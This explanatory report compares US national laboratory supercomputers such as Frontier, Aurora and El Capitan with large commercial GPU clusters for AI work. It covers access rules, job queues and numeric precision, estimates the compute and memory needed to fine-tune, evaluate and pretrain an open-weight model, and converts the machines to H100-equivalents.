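# National Laboratory Supercomputers and Commercial GPU Clusters for Frontier AI Work

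## The two kinds of machine and the jobs they are asked to do

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers that can work together on a single problem. The United States Department of Energy (DOE) pays for several of the fastest in the world, and scientists use them to simulate things they cannot easily build or observe, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor. Companies have since built similar machines for artificial intelligence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of such machines, found a large shift in ownership from the public to the private sector. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the machines that fit its definition, and governments disclose more about theirs than companies do, so if anything it understates the shift.

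The strongest AI models are trained on commercial clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that a company owns or rents, mostly to train and serve its own or its customers' models. But many people outside these companies also want to test, adapt or even train frontier-scale models, which are close in size and training compute to the strongest available. A laboratory supercomputer may be the only large enough machine they can use. Which of these jobs can laboratory supercomputers do well, and under what conditions?

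### Who owns and runs a laboratory supercomputer

The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists 17 national laboratories, ten of them under DOE's Office of Science. At nearly all of them, the government owns the site and a private organisation runs it. The Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Congress kept the arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The government sets the research goals and controls safety, security and spending, while the contractor hires the scientists and manages daily operations. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses the supercomputer Frontier, and UChicago Argonne runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which houses the supercomputer Aurora.

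El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, belongs to another part of DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration. It grew out of a programme that keeps the nuclear stockpile safe and effective without underground test explosions, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. Frontier and Aurora serve unclassified research. Frontier is at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) and Aurora is at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), both of which are open to outsiders.

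The laboratory supercomputers' legal status as user facilities determines how open they are. Under the DOE Office of Science definition, a user facility accepts applicants regardless of nationality or employer, awards time on the merit of the proposed work, and charges nothing if the users intend to publish. Users doing proprietary work pay the full cost. The definition also bars a facility from competing with a capability that the private sector already offers. This restriction matters more for AI than for most sciences because many companies now rent out GPUs by the hour. A laboratory presumably needs a reason to host an AI project beyond saving the applicant money on chips.

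### How a large machine fits together

The basic part is the GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Used loosely, the term also covers other AI accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. Several GPUs sit in one server, called a node, along with an ordinary processor that feeds them work. A network called the interconnect joins the nodes.

Frontier is a good example because its documentation is public. Each node has four AMD packages with two GPUs apiece, so programs can use eight GPUs, each with its own memory. The peak speeds in OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* imply that a GPU reads its own memory about eight times as fast as it exchanges data with the other GPU in its package. The link between those two GPUs is about sixteen times as fast as one GPU's share of the node's connection to the interconnect. Programmers therefore try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data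 within a single node. They often can't do this with a frontier-scale model, because its weights, the numbers learned in training, may take up more memory than one node has.

A model's weights must move from storage into GPU memory before the model can run. Large machines use a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many disks so that thousands of nodes can read at once. Frontier's nodes also have their own small, fast drives, which a job can request.

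The last component is the scheduler, a program that holds each job until enough nodes are free and then starts it. Frontier's scheduler is Slurm, which is widely used. Users log in remotely and write a short script specifying how many nodes they want and for how long. OLCF measures use in node-hours (one node for one hour) and counts every node a job requested, even if the job left it idle.

### Precision, and what the TOP500 measures

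Computers store fractional numbers in a fixed number of bits. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps two or three. FP8 and FP4 are less precise still, using eight and four bits. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so software has to store a shared scaling factor with each small block of FP4 numbers.

A simulation of airflow computes the state of the air at each instant from its state an instant before, perhaps millions of times. Each step starts from the rounded results of the last, and small errors can grow until the answer is useless. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that such simulations need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data. Training an AI model tolerates more rounding, because each adjustment to the weights is already a noisy estimate from a random sample of the data,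 and a little rounding adds little to that noise. Fewer bits also mean less memory, less data to move and faster arithmetic, so chip makers have followed the demand for lower precision. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are slower in standard 64-bit arithmetic than its Hopper chips.

The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500 list, uses a 64-bit test. The test, Linpack, has the machine solve a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. Operators may choose *n* themselves and usually pick one that nearly fills the memory. The score is a fixed count of arithmetic operations divided by the time *t* taken:

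$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}n^2}{t}$$

Scores are given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and 10^18 FLOP/s is one exaflop/s. A solution counts only if it meets an accuracy bound, which implies 64-bit arithmetic according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The same page distinguishes the score from the theoretical peak, which is calculated rather than measured and which no program can exceed. How close a program comes to the peak depends heavily on software. Scott Atchley, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer, told ITPro (*Is the Top500 meaningless?*) that shortly before its first ranking, Frontier ran at about half the expected speed until engineers changed one line of code.

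For AI work, the main problem with the ranking is precision. Linpack measures only 64-bit performance, and a chip can be mediocre at 64-bit arithmetic but superb at 8-bit. Dongarra, who introduced Linpack, and Luszczek have helped to develop an alternative, HPL-MxP, which does most of the same calculation in low precision and then refines the answer step by step to 64-bit accuracy. Machines rank differently on the two benchmarks. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine, which has no GPUs, ranks first on Linpack but fourth on HPL-MxP. El Capitan moves from second to first, and Aurora overtakes Frontier.

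HPL-MxP also has a flaw, which Lockwood describes in a note titled *HPL-MxP*. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a machine's score, although the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. When 8-bit entries began to upset the ranking, the organisers required at least 16 bits. This rule keeps scores comparable but excludes the formats in which the newest AI chips are fastest. Neither test involves repeatedly reading a model's weights from memory, which is much of the work when a model produces text.

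The list also includes only machines whose owners run the test and submit the result. Microsoft has one system in the top ten, Eagle, but the much larger AI sites it advertises are not listed. A high rank is decent evidence that a machine is good at simulation, and Atchley notes that real scientific jobs on Frontier have also passed an exaflop/s. But a buyer of AI computing learns little from a high rank, and even less from a company's absence.

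### A queue and a standing service

Frontier and Aurora divide their time among many groups. In 2026, 75 projects share 60 percent of the available time on the two facilities' machines through INCITE, a programme that selects projects by peer review (OLCF, 2026). One project studies a protein on the surface of HIV, and another studies a design for a fusion plant. A University of Michigan project is already building AI models of materials on Aurora. Other programmes allocate the remaining time, and Oak Ridge alone has close to 2,000 users a year, according to its computing director, Shankar (2025).

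All of them wait in the same queue, which favours large jobs. DOE requires the two facilities to devote a large portion of their computing to jobs that need more than 20 percent of the machine, according to the DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025). Frontier's scheduler ranks jobs mostly by how long they have waited, but it adds eight days to the waiting time of a job that needs more than half the machine. Such a job can run for up to 12 hours. A job that needs about one percent of the machine or less gets no added days and has to finish within two hours, though OLCF keeps a separate queue where small jobs can run for up to 24 hours.

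A training run that takes weeks must therefore stop and restart many times. Before each time limit, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to carry on, and the next job loads it after another wait. This is tedious but workable. A chatbot is a worse fit because it has to answer at any moment and cannot wait in a queue. Users can ask OLCF to reserve nodes for a set period, but OLCF cancels the reservation if activity falls below half of the reserved resources for more than 30 minutes, so a model that sits idle between questions would soon lose its nodes.

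The owner of a commercial cluster can give one training run most of the machine for months, or keep thousands of copies of a model loaded day and night, because unrelated users do not take turns on it. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites for this kind of use. An ordinary cloud datacenter runs many small, unrelated programs, whereas Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes a single network that lets the whole site work as one supercomputer.

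Not all commercial clusters are built this way. Joining tens of thousands of GPUs takes an extra layer of network switches, which benefits only training, according to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*. Microsoft's standard GPU clusters omit that layer. In this respect, a laboratory supercomputer is more like a training cluster than a standard rented cluster is, because it was also designed to run single jobs across a large part of the machine. Laboratory supercomputers and training clusters differ more in who may use them and for how long at a time.

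The distinction between the two kinds of machine has also begun to blur at the national laboratories. Lux, an AI machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is an industry-partnered system, meaning that a company partly finances, builds or uses it. OLCF runs Lux with both Slurm and Kubernetes, which companies commonly use to keep services running, and expects to reserve some nodes for persistent services.

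### Five jobs

"Running AI" on such machines can mean quite different things. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), training alone has split from one job into several with different requirements.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A company might train a new model on trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code to predict each word from the ones before it. Groups of GPUs work on different samples of text, and after every step they combine their results across the interconnect to keep all copies of the weights identical, so one slow node delays the rest.

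Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, a chemistry group could train an existing model on its own laboratory records to predict which reactions will fail. Fine-tuning uses steps similar to those of pretraining but far fewer of them, and some methods adjust only a small number of added weights.

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, a model learns from its own graded attempts rather than from examples to imitate. It might try a programming problem fifty times while a checker runs each program, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The machine has to alternate between producing attempts and updating weights, or assign some nodes to each task. GPUs may sit idle while the slowest attempt finishes.

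Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. One copy of the model occupies a few GPUs or a few nodes, and separate copies don't need to communicate. People who run a service for the public care about how quickly a response starts and whether the system is available at all hours.

Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A safety researcher might send a model 2,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, ten times each, and count the refusals. This is mostly inference, but nobody is waiting for any single answer. The researcher can split the work into pieces and run them whenever nodes are free, so evaluation fits into a batch queue much more easily than a public chatbot does. AI agents are harder to evaluate this way because an agent may work for hours and need other software to act on.

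### Who holds the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough GPUs can run or alter the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, sometimes under licence conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data and training code private.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Customers send text over the internet to the company's cluster and get text back. They can evaluate the model from anywhere, but inference runs on the company's hardware, so a laboratory supercomputer can at most run the software around it. Customers can fine-tune the model only in the ways the company offers. Researchers generally can't read or change the calculations inside the model unless the company agrees to install the weights at the laboratory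 or give them internal access.

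## Working out how much computing a job needs

Kimi K2.7 Code, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in June 2026 for programming work, is a useful example for these calculations. It is an open-weight model, so outsiders can choose where to run it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026), the model has 1 trillion weights, also called parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.

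*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger open-weight successor with 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active. The calculation is the same, but the model needs roughly three times as much arithmetic and memory.

The amount of memory a job needs sets the minimum number of GPUs required to run it. How long the job takes depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic, although memory speed also matters when a model is generating text.

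### Counting the arithmetic

For each token, a model multiplies every active weight by an input number and adds the result to a running total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts these two operations as 2 FLOP per active weight.

Training begins with the same calculation, called the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. *CWM* (2025) explains why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass: each layer has to calculate the effect of its own weights and also the effect of its inputs, which the layer before it needs. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP, for 6 in all. With $N$ active weights and $D$ tokens:

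$$\text{inference} \approx 2ND \qquad\qquad \text{training} \approx 6ND$$

Both rules appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use them. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies the same factor of 6.

$N$ is much smaller than the full trillion because Kimi K2.7 Code is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a router picks eight of them, and a ninth expert processes every token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, about 44 million in total. Across the 60 layers that have them, the 384 experts per layer hold 1.01 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. The nine experts per layer that process a given token hold only 24 billion. Most of the other 8 billion weights in $N$ are in the parts of the model that every token passes through.

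The router may pick different experts for the next token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the 32 billion active weights, while the amount of memory depends on the full trillion. A developer can raise one of these weight counts without raising the other. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but still has 33 billion active weights.

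### An evaluation and a fine-tuning run

Suppose a safety team wants to test Kimi K2.7 Code on 10,000 agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps, running programs and reading what comes back. If the model processes 1 million tokens per task, the evaluation covers 10 billion tokens:

$$2 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} = 6.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

Now suppose a second team fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, which is several thousand books' worth of text:

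$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{9} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

A job's GPU time is its total FLOP divided by the speed the GPUs actually reach, which is their peak speed times their utilisation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the previous generation, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16. At 40 percent utilisation, the evaluation takes about 440 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning about 130. If arithmetic were the only requirement, a group could rent that much GPU time from a cloud company for a few thousand dollars at most.

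The first figure is too low, though, because the 2*N* rule leaves out attention, in which a model compares each new token with every earlier token in its context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* dropped this term from its training estimate because it was small for the models it covered, and the GPT-3 paper put it at under 10 percent. Agents work with much longer contexts. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's published settings, which include 61 layers with 64 attention heads each. At the listed head size, each head needs 320 multiplications and 320 additions per earlier token, for a total of about 2.5 million FLOP per earlier token across all layers. With 26,000 tokens of context, attention needs as much arithmetic as the weights do, and with 128,000 it needs five times as much.

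*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on an earlier model in the family, provides a check on this ratio. It reports that doubling the number of attention heads would increase the arithmetic of inference by 83 percent at a context of 128,000 tokens. Attention must therefore already account for about 83 percent of the total, which matches the ratio of five to one.

If the agent tasks average 64,000 tokens of context, the evaluation needs about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, three and a half times the first estimate. The fine-tuning figure hardly changes if the training examples are short.

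### How this compares with pretraining

The 6*ND* rule also gives how much computing it took to pretrain the example model. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that Moonshot pretrained the first version on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot then trained version K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion more. For both rounds of training together, the rule gives 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 9,000 times the simple estimate for the evaluation.

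Companies with closed models rarely publish enough to use the rule, so outsiders have to estimate the computing used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Its estimates cover all of training, so pretraining alone may have used somewhat less.

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation |
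|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.7 Code on 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | 130 |
| Evaluating it once on 10,000 agent tasks (2*N* rule) | 6.4 × 10^20 | 440 |
| Pretraining up to Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 4 million |
| Training GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million |
| Training GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 44 million |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million |

The figures for the closed models are uncertain. Where it can, Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, as it did for GPT-4. It had less information about GPT-4.5 and labels that estimate low-precision. When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But even a fivefold error would make little difference here, because the jobs being compared differ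 by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and larger training runs have very likely taken place since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. According to the same page, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which could do that much arithmetic in about 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. But a newer model does not always take more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and concentrated on the later stages of training.

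A machine far too small to pretrain a frontier model can therefore have ample processing power to evaluate or fine-tune one. Whether it can actually do so depends first on its memory.

### Memory for running a model

The space a model's weights take up is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). FP8 halves that to 1 TB, and a 4-bit format halves it again to 500 gigabytes (GB). Real files are a little larger. Moonshot stores the expert weights of Kimi K2.7 Code at 4 bits each, but each group of 32 also needs a shared scaling factor, and the company keeps attention and some other parts at higher precision. This brings the model to nearly 600 GB.

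A running model also needs working memory for its context. Attention uses a set of numbers calculated from each earlier token, and the software stores these in what engineers call the KV cache so that it does not have to calculate them again for every new token. Kimi K2.7 Code stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 35,000 in all. The cache for one task takes up

$$\text{layers} \times \text{numbers per layer} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens of context}$$

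At one byte per number, the model's longest context of 262,144 tokens takes up 9.2 GB in compressed form. Storing the full set of numbers for all 64 heads would take about 36 times as much memory, more than 300 GB for a single task. But according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, attention on the compressed numbers takes roughly three times as much arithmetic while the model is writing.

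An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 640 GB. Loading the model's weights would leave about 40 GB, enough for four tasks at full length. Sixteen GPUs would leave 680 GB, enough for more than 70. Doubling the hardware therefore allows around eighteen times as many simultaneous tasks, so a team whose model barely fits on a machine should probably ask for more GPUs.

### Memory for changing a model

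Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory than running the model. *ZeRO* (2019) sets out the usual count for training with Adam, the standard method for updating weights. For each weight, the machine stores:

- the weight itself in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, the result of the backward pass, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, so that very small updates don't vanish in rounding (4 bytes)
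- a running average of the gradient and another of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each update (8 bytes)

The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB for the example model. All trillion weights count, because any expert may need an update. The total leaves out the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, as *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) points out, but it is still a reasonable guide. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), fully fine-tuning a model of 13 billion weights with Adam took 239 GB, compared with the 208 GB estimated at 16 bytes per weight.

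No single GPU has to hold everything. *ZeRO* describes how to split Adam's data, then the gradients and finally the weights among the GPUs, and *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) starts from the same 16-byte count for training on Oak Ridge's machine. Splitting the data does not reduce the total, so the example model still needs at least 200 H100s to hold its 16 TB. In principle, those GPUs could finish the 130 GPU-hours of arithmetic in 40 minutes, so a team that wants to fine-tune the whole model needs a large machine for a short time.

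Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, avoid most of this. The team freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. Take a matrix $W$ that turns 8,192 inputs into 7,168 outputs, which is the size of one of the attention matrices in Kimi K2.7 Code. It has 59 million weights. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, $A$ with 16 rows and 8,192 columns and $B$ with 7,168 rows and 16 columns, and the layer now calculates

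$$y = Wx + BAx$$

The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, but $A$ and $B$ together have only 246,000 weights, 0.4 percent as many as $W$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Only $A$ and $B$ need gradients, 32-bit copies and running averages. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but uses more memory.

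Adapters of rank 16 on all the attention matrices of the example model would have about 61 million weights, and their training state would fit in 1 GB, compared with 16 TB for training the whole model. The frozen model must still be in memory, so the job needs somewhat more memory than the 600 GB to 2 TB that the model's weights occupy. Choosing where to put adapters is harder in a mixture-of-experts model, because including every expert at the same rank would add 10 billion weights and about 160 GB of training state.

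Adapters save much less arithmetic than memory. The backward pass no longer calculates gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to go through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. Training therefore takes about 4 FLOP per active weight instead of about 6. Adapters can also change the model only in limited ways, so they may fall short where full fine-tuning would succeed, particularly if the model has a lot to learn.

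### Why writing is slower than reading

Utilisation of 40 percent is a fair assumption for training, but it can fall far lower when a model is writing text. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, so each weight that a GPU fetches from memory serves thousands of tokens. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the GPUs must fetch the weights again for every step and spend most of their time waiting for them.

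Epoch AI worked through this case for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, which has the same architecture as K2.7 Code. If 100 simultaneous users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give about 0.1 seconds to process all the prompts and about 0.9 seconds to generate the answers, so an output token takes around 70 times as long as an input token. The chips spend only about 3 percent of the generation time on arithmetic. At 3 percent utilisation instead of 40, the evaluation would take about 5,900 GPU-hours instead of 440.

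The main remedy is to serve many users together, because the GPUs can then use each fetched weight for all of them. In the same example, adding users raises the rack's total output up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and more users only make each answer slower. With 25,000 tokens of context, the limit is only 130 users. Evaluations are well suited to this approach because a team with 10,000 independent tasks can run hundreds at once.

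Those formulas describe ideal hardware. Epoch AI compared them with 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed. The memory figure also includes the effect of time spent moving data between GPUs. All the runs used Nvidia hardware, so a laboratory with other GPUs would have to measure its own percentages.

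Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor way to compare machines for this kind of work. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Adding GPUs does little to shorten a single long task. If a task involves a million tokens, the model might write 300,000 of them. At 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, the writing alone would take almost two and a half hours, which is longer than Frontier's main queue lets a small job run.

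### What raises the bill

Long agent runs can need far more computing than the length of their transcripts suggests. An agent that takes 100 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to its context, processes 200,000 tokens if the software keeps the cache between steps. If the software discards the cache and rereads the whole context at every step, the agent processes 10 million tokens, about 50 times as many. Moonshot's prices reflect the difference, at $0.95 per million new input tokens and $0.19 per million cached ones. But a cache takes up GPU memory even while the agent waits for a program to finish, so a team short of memory may have to discard some caches and repeat the computation.

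Repeating an evaluation multiplies the computing it needs, but a single run may give a misleading score because a model's answers vary between attempts. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot averaged scores over three runs for two of its tests of Kimi K2.7 Code, and over ten runs for some of the programming tests of K2.6. Ten runs of the 10,000 tasks would take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, including attention. Comparing five versions of the model would raise the total to about 10^23 FLOP. That is no longer negligible, at one sixtieth of the computing Moonshot used for pretraining up to K2.5.

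In reinforcement learning, the model first writes an attempt, which takes 2 FLOP per active weight per token, and then trains on it, which takes 6 more. Training Kimi K2.7 Code on 20,000 programming problems, with 50 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, would involve 100 billion tokens. By the simple rules, that takes about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 130 times as much as the fine-tuning run. The hardware also runs at low utilisation while the model is writing.

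AI companies work at an even larger scale. The newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes (small isolated computers in which an agent can act) for Kimi K3's reinforcement learning. If each sandbox held one 100,000-token attempt, which is only a guess, the computation would total about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Moonshot used to pretrain the original Kimi K2.

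## Comparing Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan with the largest commercial clusters

Laboratories usually rate their machines by Linpack score, while companies announce a number of chips or megawatts. These figures do not convert directly into one another, but readers can compare laboratory supercomputers with commercial clusters by peak speed in BF16 or FP8, which they can calculate if they know the type and number of chips in each machine.

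### The three laboratory machines

Frontier is the oldest of the three and entered the TOP500 in June 2022. OLCF lists 9,856 nodes, each with four AMD MI250X packages and 512 GB of GPU memory. AMD rates an MI250X at 383 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) in BF16. The chip does not support FP8. It supports 8-bit integers (INT8), but AMD lists the same peak speed for them as for BF16, so using 8-bit numbers on Frontier saves memory but no arithmetic time.

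Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel Max 1550 GPUs each, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*. Each node has 768 GB of GPU memory, 50% more than a Frontier node. The GPU's matrix units accept BF16 and the integer formats INT8 and INT4, but the paper *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) does not list FP8 among their inputs. In the facility's *Single node "GPU-Peak" benchmarks*, one node reached 2,645 teraflop/s in BF16 and about twice as many operations per second in INT8. INT8 could therefore speed up inference for models converted to integers. It helps less with training because gradients vary too widely for the evenly spaced values of an integer format.

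El Capitan uses the AMD MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package with 128 GB of shared memory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 11,520 nodes with four of these chips each. Of the three machines, only El Capitan supports FP8. AMD rates each chip at 981 teraflop/s in BF16 and 1,961 in FP8.

The BF16 rating implies 45.2 exaflop/s for all of El Capitan, but the laboratory's page gives a half-precision total of 18.2. The lower figure is probably a mistake. TOP500 reports that El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark. That would be 92 percent of the lower total, although El Capitan reaches just 64 percent of its peak on ordinary Linpack.

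Most outside researchers also cannot use El Capitan because it is used for classified work. The laboratory's unclassified machine, Tuolumne, has the same chips but a tenth as many nodes.

All three machines use HPE's Slingshot 11 interconnect in a dragonfly arrangement. On Aurora, each rack of 64 nodes forms a group whose switches all connect directly to one another, and two links join each pair of groups. Data therefore crosses only a few switches between any two nodes. The figures from Allen and colleagues imply that the links between groups can carry about 65 percent of what all the nodes can send at once. A node can send 200 GB per second on Aurora and 100 GB per second on Frontier or El Capitan. El Capitan's chips do BF16 arithmetic 2.6 times as fast as Frontier's but have the same network speed, so they are more likely to sit idle waiting for data during training.

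The table compares Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan with two of the largest commercial sites. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Stargate Abilene, in Texas, belongs to Oracle and serves OpenAI.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listed or running | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| GPU | AMD MI250X | Intel Max 1550 | AMD MI300A | Nvidia B200, B300 | Nvidia B300 and others |
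| Number of GPUs | 39,424 | 63,744 | 46,080 | about 580,000 | over 302,400 |
| Memory per GPU | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 192 GB (B200), 288 GB (B300) | 288 GB (B300) |
| Memory per node | 512 GB | 768 GB | 512 GB | 14 to 21 TB per 72-GPU rack | 21 TB per 72-GPU rack (B300) |
| Lowest floating-point precision | BF16 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 |
| BF16 peak, exaflop/s | 15.1 | 28.1 (measured) | 45.2 | 1,460 | 1,010 |
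| FP8 peak, exaflop/s | none | none | 90.4 | 2,920 | 2,020 |
| H100-equivalents | 15,300 | 28,400 | 45,700 | 1,475,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Interconnect, per node | Slingshot 11, 100 GB/s | Slingshot 11, 200 GB/s | Slingshot 11, 100 GB/s | – | – |
| Power | 24.6 MW | 38.7 MW | 29.7 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |
| Linpack, exaflop/s | 1.353 | 1.012 | 1.809 | no entry | no entry |

The commercial figures are estimates for late November 2026. Their BF16 peaks assume that the chips run BF16 at half their FP8 speed, as the H100 does. The rack figures assume Nvidia's 72-GPU design, in which all the GPUs share fast links. The power figures for the laboratory machines come from the TOP500 list, while those for the commercial sites are the amount of power the computing hardware can draw.

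### Why the largest AI machines are missing from the TOP500

The top ten systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list are the same as in June (TOP500, 2026). Only 27 of the 500 systems are new, the fewest ever. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, leads with 2.198 exaflop/s, followed by El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. Germany's JUPITER Booster is the only other system to reach one exaflop/s, with a score of exactly 1.000 exaflop/s.

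Three of the top ten belong to companies: two to the Italian energy company Eni and one, Eagle, in seventh place, to Microsoft. TOP500 (2026) gives Eagle a score of 0.561 exaflop/s and a core count that corresponds to 14,400 H100s, or about 39 teraflop/s per H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s at xAI's first Colossus site in March 2025. If those chips matched the speed of Eagle's, Colossus would score 7.8 exaflop/s, three and a half times as much as LineShine. A larger machine would lose some efficiency, but Colossus would probably still rank first.

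Submission to the list is voluntary, and companies have little to gain from it. The test occupies the whole machine. According to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, that system's first ranked run took an hour and three quarters. Operators also usually need many attempts to tune the software. A company would have to take a cluster away from paying work to measure 64-bit arithmetic, which its AI models hardly use. It would also reveal the cluster's size to competitors. Owners of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, have even less reason to take part because those chips have weaker 64-bit arithmetic.

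### Converting a laboratory machine to H100-equivalents

The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. For Frontier, the starting point is a Linpack score of 1.353 exaflop/s, which is 66 percent of its 64-bit peak of 2.056. Neither number is enough to calculate the BF16 peak, because the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed differs from chip to chip. The calculation has to go back to the chips:

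$$39{,}424 \text{ packages} \times 3.83 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s} = 1.51 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

This is 15.1 exaflop/s, about eleven times the Linpack score. The next step is to divide by the BF16 peak of one H100. A footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives 989.4 teraflop/s for Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory:

$$\frac{1.51 \times 10^{19}}{9.894 \times 10^{14}} \approx 15{,}300 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

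The same steps give 45,700 H100-equivalents for El Capitan. For Aurora, multiplying the measured speed of one node by the machine's 10,624 nodes gives 28.1 exaflop/s, or 28,400 H100-equivalents. This figure is not quite comparable with the others because it is based on a measured speed, while they are theoretical peaks. The facility also ran its benchmarks on pre-production software and chose the problem sizes that gave the best results.

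Aurora has a lower Linpack score than Frontier but nearly twice its BF16 speed. Eagle's Linpack score is 41 percent of Frontier's, but its 14,400 H100s have almost the same BF16 peak as Frontier.

Epoch AI, whose figures for commercial sites appear in the table, compares chips at 8-bit precision. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

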